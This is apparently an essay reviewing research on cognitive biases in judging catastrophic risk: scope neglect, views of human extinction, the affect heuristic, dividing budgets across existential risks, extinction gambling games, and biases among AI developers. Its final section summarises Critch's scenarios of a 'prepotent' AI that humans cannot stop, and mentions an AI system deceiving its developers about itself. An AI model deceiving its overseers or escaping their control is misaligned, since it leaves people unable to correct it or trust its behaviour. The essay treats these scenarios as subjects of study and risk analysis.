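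In their explanation, people value a problem by a single mental image. The story of the ponds calls up "an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil", and people pay according to how they feel about that bird. The number of birds has little influence unless something draws attention to it, and even then people add its effect to that of the feeling instead of multiplying the two. In one experiment, Kahneman and Ritov varied both the appeal of an animal species and how far its population had fallen. Larger declines drew larger contributions, but the increase was about the same for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied, a steep decline would have raised contributions more for the popular species.

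Another proposal is that feeling grows with the logarithm of the number, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from 10 million deaths to 100 million would then feel like no larger an increase than going from 10 to 100. The water study fits this proposal if each tenfold rise in risk adds about $4, though two points cannot establish the shape of a curve. The bird study fits less well, because the first tenfold increase added nothing.

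*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) provides newer evidence for the logarithmic pattern. In the study, 25 people imagined being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of 12 projects to save people from floods. Spending rose by about £13,800 with each tenfold increase in the number saved. Participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain and £2,972 per person to save five, so they gave only 13 percent more in total to save five people than to save one. The spending limit lowers the amount per person when a project saves thousands, but few participants reached it for the small groups.

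The same people read headlines about lives at risk while in a brain scanner. Their neural responses to British cases weakened as the number of people rose, but their responses to possible losses of lottery credits increased with the size of the loss. These participants still allotted more money to larger groups, so a weaker neural response evidently did not mean a lower valuation.

A third explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay enough to feel that they have done their part, and that amount depends on the person rather than on the number of birds. A related idea is that people have a sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it no matter which environmental problem the survey mentions. Kahneman and colleagues report a finding that fits both ideas. People asked only about oil spills off Alaska would pay $85 for protection. When people instead named a sum for environmental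 protection in general and then divided it among causes, they allotted 29 cents to protection from the spills.

If people give to feel satisfied, showing them larger numbers should not change what they give. Researchers have tested this with unit asking, a technique in which people say how much they would donate to help one person, then how much to help a group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four donation studies with a total of 2,045 participants. Donations did not rise with group size, even when the questions moved up to the full group in steps. Asking about one person first did raise donations, but only by a single increase unrelated to group size.

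A fifth study in the series, with 537 participants, used contingent valuation instead of donations, and answers rose with scope whichever way the question was asked. Scope neglect therefore depends on the task. The result also fits poorly with the older research, because the bird study and other classic examples of neglect used contingent valuation too.

People also respond more to a number when they can tell whether it is large. In a 2002 study that Yudkowsky describes, participants rated their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98 percent of 150 lives, even though that is fewer. Most people can't tell whether 150 lives is a lot for airport equipment to save, but they can see that 98 percent is close to the maximum.

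### Extinction and near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99 percent to everyone was worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because only extinction would end humanity's future, though he expected most people to disagree.

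Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested that prediction in a set of studies with 2,507 British and American adults and Oxford students. They changed the three outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. They lowered the middle figure to make recovery more plausible, and replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe". Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent or between 80 and 100 percent. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

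Other participants saw one of four altered versions:

- The catastrophe killed 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras.
- It left 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children, but killed nobody.
- It killed people as in the original, but a reminder asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. The text explained that humanity could recover from the loss of 80 percent and go on to a long future.
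- Humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column shows results for a separate group of people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
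|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Unable to have children | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very long and good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

As Parfit predicted, a minority of each of the three lay groups found extinction uniquely bad in the original version. The share was larger in every altered version, although chance could explain the US increase in the version about infertility.

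Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and neglect what happens afterward. Anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, because killing 80 percent of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20 percent, so the majority's answer is not scope neglect. The zebra result fits a focus on immediate harm, since people presumably grieve less for individual zebras, but it may also arise because conservation campaigns have taught people to think of animals in terms of species.

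The version with the reminder is the most informative about how people judge extinction. The description of a wonderful future gives people new facts about what extinction would destroy, so they can reasonably change their answers. The reminder mostly points out something they could have worked out for themselves, yet it doubled the British figure. Schubert, the lead researcher, says in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the experiments, that views about extinction may be less stable than most because the questions are hard and few people have thought about them.

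That instability makes the original 23 percent a poor guide to what people would believe after reflection, but the 50 percent may be no better, because the reminder told participants what to consider and some may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans thought the first 80 percent of deaths was the greater loss. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this is weak evidence about the effect of reflection because they may differ from others in many ways.

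Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to scope neglect in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They split 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked both how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 percent in the group asked about extinction first, and 9.5 percent in the group that had already answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million.

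Comparing extinction with a smaller disaster thus halved the threshold, but it did not change how strongly people favored preventing extinction over spending on areas such as healthcare. Both thresholds are far higher than expected deaths alone would suggest. Someone who judged only by expected deaths, and who would give top priority to saving a city from certain destruction, would give the same priority to preventing extinction at a probability of about 1 in 8,000. People may have other reasons for a high threshold, such as doubt that anyone can find effective measures.

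### Is extinction treated as a story?

Yudkowsky suggested that extinction triggers a different way of thinking. The worst catastrophes in history killed tens of millions of people. He wrote that when people consider anything larger, they seem to enter a "separate magisterium", where the end of the world belongs with myths, novels and films. People who would never hurt a child may then say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. Extinction would kill their own family and friends, but the phrase "human extinction" does not bring those deaths to mind.

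He called this an anecdotal observation, and it remains one. Coleman and colleagues found that 66 to 70 percent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 6 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. A sizable minority therefore does not call extinction bad, but the surveys do not show whether these people were thinking of it as a story. Some may hold a considered view, for example that humanity does too much harm to other species.

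The experiments by Schubert and colleagues count somewhat against the idea that huge numbers make people stop caring about deaths, because participants cared so much about the deaths of the first 80 percent of people. Researchers could test the idea directly by describing the same catastrophe in two ways, as "human extinction" and as the death of everyone in the participant's family, city, country and the rest of the world, and comparing how bad people think it is.

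### Feelings about a technology

People's views of a dangerous technology may also depend on whether they like it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. People judge both risk and benefit from a general good or bad feeling, so something they like seems both useful and safe, as unfamiliar stocks did to the financial analysts described earlier. But great benefits can come with large or small risks, and society tends to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

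Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this on 213 students in Oregon. The students rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the texts described either the risk or the benefit, but not both, as high or low. Reading that the benefit was high lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies. Reading that the risk was low raised average benefit ratings, from 5.25 to 6.02 on a ten-point scale for nuclear power.

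The effect was unreliable for any one person. The texts changed the intended rating only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicts in 45 percent of cases and the opposite way in 23 percent.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), a much larger replication with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, supports most of the result. Telling people that a technology had high benefits lowered its perceived risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, and telling them that it had high risks lowered its perceived benefit by 1.01 points. But telling them that it had low benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment proves that feeling is the cause, because people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

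The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, either at their own pace or in about five seconds each. If haste makes people rely on feeling, it should strengthen the tendency to see risky things as useless. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.33 without a time limit and −0.45 with one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Yudkowsky wrote that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relationship, which is more than this comparison supports. The gap was wider (−0.12 and −0.37) when the researchers correlated ratings across students for each item.

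Surveys about AI show the same inverse pattern. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the public rated statements about what AI might do, and the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.52. This need not be a bias, since some uses of AI may really be both more dangerous and less useful than others. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found the pattern among AI experts as well as the public. Perceived benefits influenced both groups' overall judgment of AI about equally, but perceived risks influenced the experts' judgment less. The experts' greater familiarity with AI might explain the difference, but we can't tell from the survey which group weighs the risks correctly.

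The affect heuristic would be especially misleading for AI if AI's benefits and risks have the same source. A system able to do advanced scientific research could help people cure diseases but could also help someone design a weapon. News of a medical breakthrough should then raise estimates of AI's capacity to both help and harm, but a person who relies on feeling will conclude that AI is safer. Conversely, someone alarmed by talk of extinction may underrate what AI could do for medicine. In the replication, news of risk affected perceived benefit more than news of benefit affected perceived risk.

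Yudkowsky recalled making the first of these errors himself. When he began thinking about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the largest benefits and felt no anxiety about it, while biotechnology seemed less useful and more worrying. After years of more detailed work, he still expected AI to bring the most benefit, but he had come to think that more powerful technologies also carried more difficult risks.

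### Which of these judgments are errors

Scope neglect is the easiest to call a bias. Saving 20,000 lives means saving 2,000 and then 18,000 more, so it should be worth more, even if people disagree about how much. Someone who values the two equally is treating the extra 18,000 lives as worth nothing. Few people would defend that if they saw both figures, but each participant in the bird study saw only one.

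The case is weaker where people were not stating a value. A donor with $50 to spare can reasonably give it to whichever appeal arrives, however large or small the problem it describes. Kahneman and colleagues argue that even answers to contingent valuation surveys express an attitude, much as a rating from 1 to 7 would. If so, an official who reads "$88" as the price of 200,000 birds makes a more serious mistake than the people who gave that answer.

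Judgments about extinction have no such agreed standard. Some philosophers hold that extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and death it caused, and that nobody is wronged by never being born. They can consistently say that the first 80 percent of deaths is a greater loss than the last 20 percent. Others, including Parfit, count the lives that would otherwise have followed, which could vastly outnumber those of people alive today. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

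How bad extinction would be depends on more than the value of future lives. Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Someone who denies that unborn people lose anything could still think extinction uniquely bad because it would end all human culture.

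Overlooking something one cares about can be an error. Participants who would have changed their answer after the reminder, and stood by the change, were making a mistake by their own standard. The British results suggest that this could apply to about a quarter of participants, if the reminder worked by prompting thought and not by hinting at an answer. The high figure among people focused on existential risk does not show that the rest of the public is wrong, because Schubert and colleagues limited that group to people who already considered reducing that risk their most important cause.

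## Dividing resources and taking gambles when extinction is possible

Researchers can most easily show that a choice is biased when they can calculate the best choice and compare it with what people did. Real decisions about extinction rarely allow this, but a few recent experiments do, because they state all the probabilities and give participants a definite goal. The goal is either to make humanity's survival as likely as possible or to win as much money as possible in a game that can end early.

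### Why survival probabilities multiply

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, studied how people divide a fixed budget among several threats to humanity. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the threats are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Protection against one extinction risk is worth little if another is almost certain to kill everyone anyway. Most spending decisions don't have this problem. A health service that treats two diseases can add up the lives it saves, and curing a patient of one disease is worth just as much if the work on the other fails.

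Elga and colleagues describe each risk by two numbers. Baseline survival, s, is the chance of surviving the risk if nobody spends anything on it. Addressability, a, is how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to this risk. They assume that the increase is proportional to spending, so spending a share v of the budget raises the chance of survival to s + av.

Suppose that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on one catastrophe would raise the first chance to 9 percent or the second to 80 percent. Spending it on the first is better, even though that chance rises by only 5 percentage points, compared with 40 for the second. Some division of the money between the two is better still.

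| Share spent on first risk | Share spent on second risk | Chance of surviving first | Chance of surviving second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

The best division depends on the ratio s/a, which Elga and colleagues call a risk's complacency. A low ratio means that the danger is great, or that money does a lot to reduce it, or both. The share of the budget that each risk should get is

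v = 1/k + (average ratio − the risk's own ratio),

where k is the number of risks that receive any money and the average covers only those risks. To find k, start by including every risk. If the formula gives the risk with the highest ratio zero or less, drop that risk and calculate again. In the example, the ratios are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1.0, with an average of 0.9. The first risk should therefore get 0.5 + 0.1, or 60 percent of the budget.

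The rule follows from writing the chance of surviving a risk, s + av, as a times (s/a + v). Spending does not change a, so the best plan maximizes the product of the terms (s/a + v). The total of these terms is fixed at the sum of the ratios s/a plus the budget, and numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. In the example, the terms start at 0.8 and 1.0, and the best plan raises both to 1.4. When one risk's ratio is so high that the budget cannot bring the others up to it, that risk gets nothing.

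### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans, recruited online, to imagine running an organization that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters, aiming to minimize the chance that any of them happened. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120.

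Participants correctly gave more money to the risks it could reduce more, but they spread it too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if three risks get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.03 for the participants' allocations. Part of that gap may come from averaging across participants. If one person gives everything to the first risk and another gives everything to the second, their average is an even split that neither of them chose.

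People also gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Misunderstanding the goal does not seem to explain this. Someone who mistakenly tried to maximize the sum of the three survival chances would put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, and people's answers fitted that rule poorly.

A simple model fitted better. It gives each risk a score,

w = −β₁ × (s / total of all s) + β₂ × (a / total of all a),

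and converts the scores into shares of the budget, with each risk's share proportional to e to the power w. The weights β₁ and β₂ represent how strongly people respond to baseline survival and to addressability. A person who used this model would treat danger and addressability as two separate considerations, instead of dividing one by the other. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average allocations, compared with 0.74 for the best allocations.

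Elga and colleagues fitted the same model to the best allocations and got weights of 3.63 for baseline survival and 2.98 for addressability. The participants' weights were 0.97 and 2.39, so they gave addressability most of the weight it deserved but baseline survival only about a quarter.

In a second experiment with 1,289 new participants, Elga and colleagues tested whether a clearer presentation would help. One group read about the same problems in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group also saw how much the full budget would multiply that chance, which is the same information as the ratio. In the two-risk example, the multipliers would be 2.25 and 2, showing that the first risk is the better single investment. But 59 percent of people in this group failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about 34 percent in the other group.

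Neither presentation helped. Elga and colleagues report that average allocations did not differ between versions, but their main test could not have found a difference, because the three shares always add up to the whole budget and so average one third whatever people do. Allocations in the new versions correlated strongly with those in the original (0.83 and 0.90), but their correlation with the best allocations fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The weight on baseline survival also fell, to 0.34 and 0.40. If anything, people did worse when the problem was about survival than when it was about disaster.

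### What the error costs

Elga and colleagues measured errors in shares of the budget, which doesn't show how much survival probability people lost. In the two-risk example, an even split gives a 3.90 percent chance of survival, compared with 3.92 percent for the best division. Small departures from the best division reduce the chance of survival very little, because the loss grows with the square of the departure.

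But people might do worse than an even split. With the weights fitted to the first experiment, the model predicts that they would spend only 26 percent of the money on the first risk, giving a survival chance of 3.68 percent, about 6 percent below the best achievable chance. This prediction is only a rough guide, because the weights come from problems with three risks.

An even split is much worse when the ratios are far apart. Suppose the budget could raise the chance of surviving one risk from 5 to 55 percent, or the chance of surviving another from 90 to 95 percent. Spending everything on the first gives a 49.5 percent chance of surviving both, while an even split gives 27.75 percent. The model predicts that people would avoid the worst mistakes because they consider addressability. They would put 94 percent of the money on the first risk, which gives about a 47 percent chance of surviving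 both.

The risks in the experiment were also unusually high. In the article's illustrative example, the three disasters have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, so humanity starts with less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving. When Elga presented the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a reader objected that real risks are much smaller. When risks are small, the reduction in total risk is close to the sum of the separate reductions, and the baseline chance of survival hardly matters.

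Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement to the first adds 10 percent more to the overall chance of survival than the same improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80 percent, it adds about 24 percent more. So neglecting baseline survival is a serious error only for someone who thinks at least one of the risks is large.

Spreading money too evenly can still waste a significant part of its benefit when risks are small. Suppose there are two risks of 10 percent each, and the budget could cut the first by 5 points or the second by 2.5. Without spending, the chance of surviving both is 81 percent. Spending everything on the first risk raises it to 85.5 percent. An even split raises it only to 84.4 percent, losing about a quarter of the possible gain.

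That calculation depends on the last dollar doing as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in most cases. The first million dollars spent on tracking asteroids probably achieves more than the hundredth, and where returns diminish, it is correct to spread the money to some extent. People who spread the money may have been following a habit that works reasonably well elsewhere.

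Poor estimates can lower the chance of survival more than a poor division of the budget does. Suppose that in the original example the budget would raise the chance of surviving the first risk by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. The first risk should then get 20 percent of the money, not 60. A planner who kept to the 60/40 split would have a 3.08 percent chance of survival instead of 3.24. That loss is eight times as large as the loss from dividing the money evenly when the estimates are right.

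### Putting the weakest link first

In earlier experiments, people made the opposite error. Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, studied lotteries that paid out only if two independent events both happened. For example, one event might have a 20 percent chance and the other a 40 percent chance. Raising the first to 35 percent or the second to 70 percent would make the overall chance 14 percent, so a player should be indifferent between the two.

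In the first experiment, participants could improve the chance of one of two events by repeatedly typing two letters. They agreed to do so 59 percent of the time when it would help the less likely event, but 49 percent of the time when it would help the more likely one by an equally valuable amount. The preference persisted in a second experiment, even though helping the more likely event was worth slightly more. In a scenario about developing a self-driving car, 87 percent of 67 managers chose to help the team that was less likely to finish on time, although helping the other team would have been equally valuable.

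Lewis and colleagues think that people compare the obstacles, see the worst one as the problem and judge actions by what they do to that obstacle. Elga and colleagues, by contrast, found that people put too little money on the worst risk. The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in the lottery experiments usually chose between improving and not improving one event, or between two improvements of equal value. Those in the budget experiments could hedge, but the best plan often put most of the money on the most dangerous risk, so anyone who hedged would seem to neglect it.

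Attention may also affect these choices. Lewis and colleagues excluded many people who misunderstood the task or rushed it, leaving 248 of a planned 600 in one experiment. In some of the experiments, the excluded participants tended to prefer the larger percentage-point improvement, which usually meant neglecting the weakest link. No experiment has given the same people both kinds of task, so it is unclear whether a real committee would spend too much or too little on the greatest danger.

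Elga and colleagues recommend that advisers present whole budgets instead of comparing projects one by one. Each budget would come with an estimate of how much it reduces total risk, so a minister would only have to pick the one with the largest reduction. They did not test this recommendation, but two of the lottery experiments are relevant to it.

In one experiment, 64 percent of participants preferred to improve the less likely event when they had to choose between two improvements. Other participants chose between the two complete lotteries that would result, and they split 50–50. In the other experiment, participants learned how each improvement would change the overall chance of winning, but still favored the less likely event by 5 percentage points. Comparing finished plans therefore seems to help, but adding the effect on the overall chance to each project's description may not be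 enough. However, the complete lotteries were equally good, so the even split shows only that the preference disappeared, not that people would find the best plan among unequal ones.

### A gamble that can end the game

Dividing a budget is one kind of decision about extinction. Another is whether to accept some risk of it for the sake of a benefit. Maier and colleagues designed their Extinction Gambling Task to study this second kind. Players made 100 choices between two options:

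- **Safe:** a 50 percent chance of winning 1p, and otherwise nothing.
- **Risky:** a 47.5 percent chance of winning 10p, a 47.5 percent chance of nothing and a 5 percent chance of "extinction".

After extinction, a mushroom cloud replaced the piggy bank on the screen and the player could win nothing more. Players in the Keep condition kept what they had already won, while those in the Lose condition lost it. The final sample had 157 people, 90 in Keep and 67 in Lose. All players knew all the odds and received their winnings as a bonus.

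A gamble is worth 4.75p on average and a safe choice only 0.5p, so the gamble always looks better by itself. But it also risks the money the player could have won later. In Keep, that amount shrinks as the game goes on and is zero in the last round, so players should make all their safe choices first and gamble at the end.

The moment to switch follows from a short calculation. Let V(N) be the average winnings, in pounds, from gambling in each of N remaining rounds. The first gamble pays 0.0475 on average and leaves the player in the game 95 percent of the time, so

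V(N) = 0.0475 + 0.95 × V(N − 1), with V(0) = 0.

If n rounds will follow the current one and the player will gamble in all of them, gambling now is worth 0.0475 + 0.95 × V(n), and playing safe now is worth 0.005 + V(n). Gambling is better when 0.05 × V(n) is less than 0.0425, or when V(n) is below 0.85. V(43) is about 0.845 and V(44) is about 0.851, so the player should gamble once 43 or fewer rounds remain after the current one. The best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and gamble in the last 44.

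That plan earns £1.13 on average, compared with 94p for gambling from the start and 50p for never gambling. It is the best strategy in this condition, but only about 10 percent of players who follow it reach the end without going extinct, since 0.95⁴⁴ is about 0.10.

In Lose, a gamble also endangers what the player has already won, so players should instead gamble early, when they have little to lose, and become more careful as their winnings grow. Roughly, a gamble is worthwhile as long as the winnings so far plus the average winnings from playing safe in all later rounds total less than 85p. A player with ordinary luck reaches that total after about eight gambles. About two thirds of players survive eight gambles, which matches the 67 percent survival rate that Maier and colleagues calculate for the best strategy.

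Players understood the difference between the conditions. In round 50, the estimated share of risky choices was 47 percent in Keep and 10 percent in Lose. Risky choices became more common over time in Keep and less common in Lose, as they should. Maier and colleagues were surprised by how closely the pattern in Lose matched the best strategy. They had not expected that strategy to start with gambling and had needed a computer to find it.

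Maier and colleagues measured caution by how many players survived to the end. In Keep, 23 percent survived, compared with the 10 percent expected under the best strategy, so players gambled too little overall. In Lose, 57 percent survived, compared with 67 percent under the best strategy. Chance could explain that gap, but with only 67 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to gamble too much.

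These results partly contradict the picture of people as reckless about extinction. But calling the players in Keep too cautious is only partly right, because they also timed their gambles badly. They took too many risks while they had much to lose and too few near the end, when they had little. In round 50, for example, they gambled almost half of the time, although the best strategy at that point is never to gamble.

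Two known habits could explain the early gambles. People often judge each choice separately instead of as part of a series, and they tend to overlook what an option prevents them from earning later (opportunity cost neglect). People also underweight rare events when they learn the odds from experience, which may contribute to the gambling.

A 2018 experiment by Perfors and Van Dam, described by Maier and colleagues, suggests that caution also depends on whether a safe option exists. In the experiment, rare events could wipe out a player's earnings but let the game continue. People avoided the riskier of two lotteries when it was the only one that could produce such an event, even if it was the better choice. When both lotteries could produce one, people preferred the riskier lottery even if it was the worse choice. This might matter for a government that believes every available course could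 end in disaster, though the players planned all their choices in advance and saw no results along the way.

### Later versions of the game

*Decision making under extinction risk* (2025) extended the gambling task to three experiments, added a near-extinction event and modeled each player's strategy separately. Players' general strategies were again fairly good, but players also chased losses, neglected opportunity costs and showed scope neglect. A group can therefore look sensible on average while many of its members make predictable mistakes.

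Players did less well in a 2026 experiment, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*. Each of the 100 rounds carried a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of extinction, which took away all past and future winnings. Every 2p a player spent on a round halved its risk.

Suppose the player's past and expected future winnings come to £1. Paying 2p to cut a 10 percent risk to 5 percent saves 5p on average, and paying another 2p to cut it to 2.5 percent saves another 2.5p. A third payment would save only 1.25p, so the player should stop after spending 4p. By the same reasoning, the player should pay once to reduce a 5 percent risk and nothing to reduce a 2.5 percent risk.

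The players in the experiment spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones. They also failed to adjust their spending properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have under the best strategy. As in the main finding about budgets, people responded too weakly to differences in danger. This limits the encouraging result from the Lose condition, because people may be sensible about whether to take a gamble and still be poor at deciding how much to spend on safety.

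### From pennies to policy

Small stakes are enough to test whether people understand a problem's structure. A player who gambles more in Keep than in Lose has understood that extinction costs more in Lose. But a player who loses 50p may have gambled for fun, and the budget experiments risked even less, because the $100 million was imaginary. Neither kind of study can show how much risk people would accept if their own lives were at stake.

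Most of the participants were members of the public recruited online. Elga and colleagues say that researchers should repeat their study with policymakers before making stronger recommendations to society. The closest test so far is the lottery research, which included 67 managers, and they showed the same preference as everyone else. But officials have time and staff, and someone with a spreadsheet could find the best division of a budget in minutes if they knew they had to multiply. The experiments are therefore better evidence about quick judgments in a meeting than about decisions that follow a formal analysis.

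The games also differ from real decisions about dangerous technology in two ways. Players knew the exact odds and could practice for 20 rounds, whereas nobody knows the odds of a catastrophe from advanced AI or can learn by repeating it. Each player who gambled also bore the whole loss. A company that risks everyone's survival may keep most of the profit, so it could have a reason to gamble even if its managers make no error of judgment.

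*Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a planned experiment on this second problem. It will compare people who face extinction risk alone with people who face it in a group, where each member may be tempted to leave the others to make sacrifices for safety. It will also test whether groups do better when their members learn the best strategy or when they can vote on what to do. Excessive risk-taking probably comes mainly from misunderstanding if teaching helps most, and from a failure to cooperate if voting does.

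## How developers and alignment researchers can misjudge their own systems

Unlike players in the extinction games, AI developers have to estimate the danger themselves, and they are judging a system they built. Critch's 2018 draft describes two ways they could get this estimate disastrously wrong. Both involve what Critch calls a prepotent system, one that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did and that humans could not stop even by working together. In the first, developers release such a system without realizing how powerful it is. In the second, they know or suspect its power but overrate its alignment with human survival.

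Critch thinks developers who misunderstand what their system can do will probably also misunderstand what it will try to do. A reader objected that these errors are independent in principle, since a team could underrate the abilities of a system that happens to be well aligned. Critch's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that powerful systems are rarely well aligned by luck.

A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load. If no comparable science exists for judging whether an AI system is controllable or aligned, its developers have to interpret their test results by intuition, and Critch expects biases to distort those judgments. Developers might also misjudge a system because it deceives them, which need not involve a bias.

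Almost no studies have measured these biases in AI developers. The existing evidence comes mainly from students, online workers and people who work on other kinds of projects. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether the biases apply to AI developers too.

### How much control developers have

The first bias on Critch's list is the illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term in 1975 for when people rate their chance of success above the real odds. She thought people mistake luck for skill when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice, practice or competition.

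*The multidimensionality of illusory judgments* (Presson, 1997) describes the original experiments. People who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted more money for it than people who had been given one. In another experiment, 36 men bet on who would draw the higher card from a deck. They bet more against a nervous opponent in a badly fitting jacket than against a confident, well-dressed one, although neither opponent could affect the cards.

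AI development has all the features that Langer listed. A team that has spent months adjusting a model until it behaves well in tests may conclude that it controls the model. But the model could behave differently in situations the team never tried, so the team might release a system it cannot stop.

The pooled evidence for the illusion of control looks solid. Besides the meta-analysis of 53 experiments that Critch cited, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) reports an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is moderate to large. But the experiments it covers measured such different things that they may not all be about the same bias.

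Langer's experiments did not ask people how much control they thought they had. Someone might have other reasons to want more money for a ticket they chose, such as liking its picture or knowing they would hate to sell it and then see it win. Presson, who coauthored the earlier meta-analysis, reports that effects were smaller when researchers asked about control directly.

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the best-known version of the illusion of control, the claim that people feel more control over a chance outcome when they make a choice. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won a small prize if the winning number was among them. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on average,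 and those who received them at random rated it at 5.45. In another experiment, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50.

Klusowski and colleagues attribute the apparent effect of choice in a few of the experiments to beliefs that people already held. Suppose some people think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they all take it and feel confident. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third of them get it. People who choose will therefore be more confident on average, even if the act of choosing makes no one more confident.

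These experiments cast doubt on choice as a cause, but they did not test practice or competition, which Langer also named. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post on statistics, cites four earlier replication attempts as further evidence that the effect is less robust than Langer's article implied.

People can also err in the opposite direction. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, report that people with a great deal of control underestimate it. Gino handled all the data for that article, but Moore writes on Many Co-Authors, a site that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that a new replication of one of the three studies largely confirmed the result.

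If people's estimates of their control drift toward the middle of the scale, developers of an easily corrected system would underestimate their control and worry too much. Developers in Critch's first scenario, who have almost no control, would overestimate it. The bias would then be most dangerous in the scenario that matters most, although no experiment has tested this with AI systems.

In findings that Presson reviews, people were less prone to the illusion when more was at stake. People who were still deciding whether to pursue a goal were also less prone to it than people who had chosen one and were working out how to reach it. A developer in the middle of a project has already chosen a goal, while a committee that is free to refuse a release is closer to still deciding.

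### Optimism and familiarity

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Critch suggests that developers might think their own system is safer than other companies' systems. They might also accept that it could harm some people but not that it could kill everyone, including themselves.

Most of the evidence comes from asking people to compare their own chance of an event, such as getting heart disease, with that of an average person of the same age and sex. They answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks have to average out to the average risk, so the mean answer should be zero, but for bad events it is usually below zero.

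Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give an example with lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6 percent who will get the disease answer +3, and the rest, whose risk really is below average, answer −1. The mean is

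0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

This looks like optimism, even though everyone has answered correctly. For the answers to balance, the people who will get cancer would have to answer almost +16, but the scale stops at +3. Small samples make the problem worse because they tend to include too few rare cases, as with the sampled gambles described earlier.

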